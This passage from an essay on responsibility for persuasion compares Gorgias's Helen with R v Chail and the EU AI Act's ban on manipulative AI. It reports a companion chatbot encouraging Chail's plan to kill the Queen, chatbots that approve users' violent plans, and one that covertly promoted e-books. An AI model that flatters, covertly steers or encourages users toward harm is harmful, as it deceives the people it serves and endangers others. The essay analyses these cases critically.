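
Helen's excuse, however, does not depend on someone else being to blame. If her love was a sickness (§19), nobody did wrong, and she is innocent only because she could not have resisted. The same reasoning applies to someone who follows a chatbot's advice. If the advice left him unable to do otherwise, he has an excuse even if the developer and the deployer did nothing wrong. If he could have refused, their guilt would not remove his, because more than one party can be fully to blame for the same act.

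### *R v Chail*

An English court dealt with a man in this position in 2023. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a rope ladder. According to the BBC (2023), he had been there for about two hours when an officer found him near the royal family's private apartments. He was wearing a mask and carrying a loaded crossbow. He said he was there to kill the Queen, and surrendered at once when the officer told him to drop the weapon. His AI "girlfriend", a companion chatbot called Sarai, had encouraged him.

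If Sarai's words persuaded Chail, then §12 read literally makes him as innocent as if he had been taken to Windsor by force. But Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him at the Central Criminal Court on 5 October 2023 (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *R -v- Chail*, 2023). The legal blog obiterj (2023) lists 44 months for an offence against the Queen under the Treason Act 1842, 16 months for having an offensive weapon and 48 months for threats to kill, a total of nine years in custody, with a further five years on licence.

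This would not have been much different if Sarai had been human. In English law, someone who knowingly encourages a crime can be guilty of an offence, but the person who commits it is guilty as well. Gorgias's defence of Helen also requires more than encouragement. Paris is supposed to have given her a wish she did not have before, whereas people who encourage someone usually support a plan he already has. Most of the extra signatures in the petition experiments came about in the same way as this ordinary encouragement.

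Chail's better excuse was his state of mind, and two psychiatrists disagreed about it. The BBC reports that Nigel Blackwood, who gave evidence for the prosecution, thought Chail had planned his actions carefully and had not fundamentally lost touch with reality. Blackwood noted that Chail had sought to apologise, which Blackwood did not expect of someone with a very powerful psychosis. Christian Brown, who had treated Chail at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, recommended a hospital order. He said Chail's relationship with Sarai was highly relevant to the diagnosis of psychosis.

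In this evidence the chatbot matters as part of an illness, and nobody suggests that its words would have been too strong for a healthy person to resist. That is closer to what Gorgias says in §19 about love as a sickness than to his argument about speech. It also fits Drake's reading of persuasion as a disease.

The sentence treats Chail as both ill and responsible. Brown wanted a hospital order, which would have taken the place of prison. The judge instead imposed prison terms with directions under the Mental Health Act 1983, which let an offender receive treatment in hospital while his sentence runs. Gorgias takes no such middle position, since for him sickness acquits Helen completely.

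Only Chail was before the court, so it did not decide whether the company behind Sarai had done anything wrong. Most of us would blame a company that knows its companion chatbots tend to approve of whatever users tell them, including plans to hurt people, and does nothing about it. Chail would still be responsible for climbing the wall. The case is also a poor guide to ordinary persuasion, because so much of it depended on his mental illness.

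### What the EU forbids

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes after the persuader and leaves the persuaded person alone. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025. It forbids companies and others to sell, supply or use an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
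2. The aim or the effect is to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. This causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. It does so in a way that causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The fines, which can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, fall on whoever supplied or used the system, and nobody has to show that the machine itself is guilty. An effect on behaviour is enough, even if nobody intended it. The European Commission accepts in its guidelines of February 2025 that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its provider intending this, so the word "purposefully" in the ban may not let careless companies escape. The ban could therefore cover some of the cases that Popova and Prokopenko describe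 as having no manipulator.

The guidelines also allow lawful persuasion and propose a way to distinguish it from manipulation. Persuasion is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves, while manipulation usually works in secret and exploits psychological weaknesses. Gorgias might object that open and honest speech shapes the soul too. The law does not need to deny this, because its test is what hearers are still able to do, and someone whose beliefs have been shaped by speech may still be able to check a claim or say no.

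The Act comes closer to Gorgias in its preamble, which says that manipulative techniques can include some that people notice but cannot control or resist. European law thus treats irresistible influence as possible, but as a special case that someone has to prove, whereas Gorgias thinks speech is irresistible whenever it persuades.

The ban would probably not cover some striking examples. It would not cover the chatbot that secretly promoted e-books, because choosing the wrong novel is not significant harm. A companion chatbot that encourages a violent man could lead to terrible harm, but it might be merely agreeable and use no manipulative technique. Article 5(1)(a) could not have applied to Chail's case anyway, since he acted in England, outside the EU, and before the Act existed.

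The third condition is hard to prove for one person. An experiment can show how many people a chatbot swayed but not which ones, and the same would be true of a company's customers. The Act also covers groups, which helps because a regulator could then rely on averages.

McKenna expects rules of this kind to cause new quarrels. If a health authority uses chatbots to recommend a vaccine, people who distrust the vaccine will call it manipulation and reject the authority's view of what counts as accurate information. He is probably right that people will quarrel over accuracy. But people who disagree about a vaccine can still agree on whether a chatbot hid who was funding it, so the rule is easier to apply to concealment than to falsehood.

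Sarra points to Article 14 of the Act, which also places some responsibility on the hearer. Whoever supervises a system that the Act classes as high-risk must be able to stay aware of the human tendency to rely too much on its output. A supervisor who knew about this tendency and approved every recommendation without reading it could not excuse herself by saying that the system had persuaded her.
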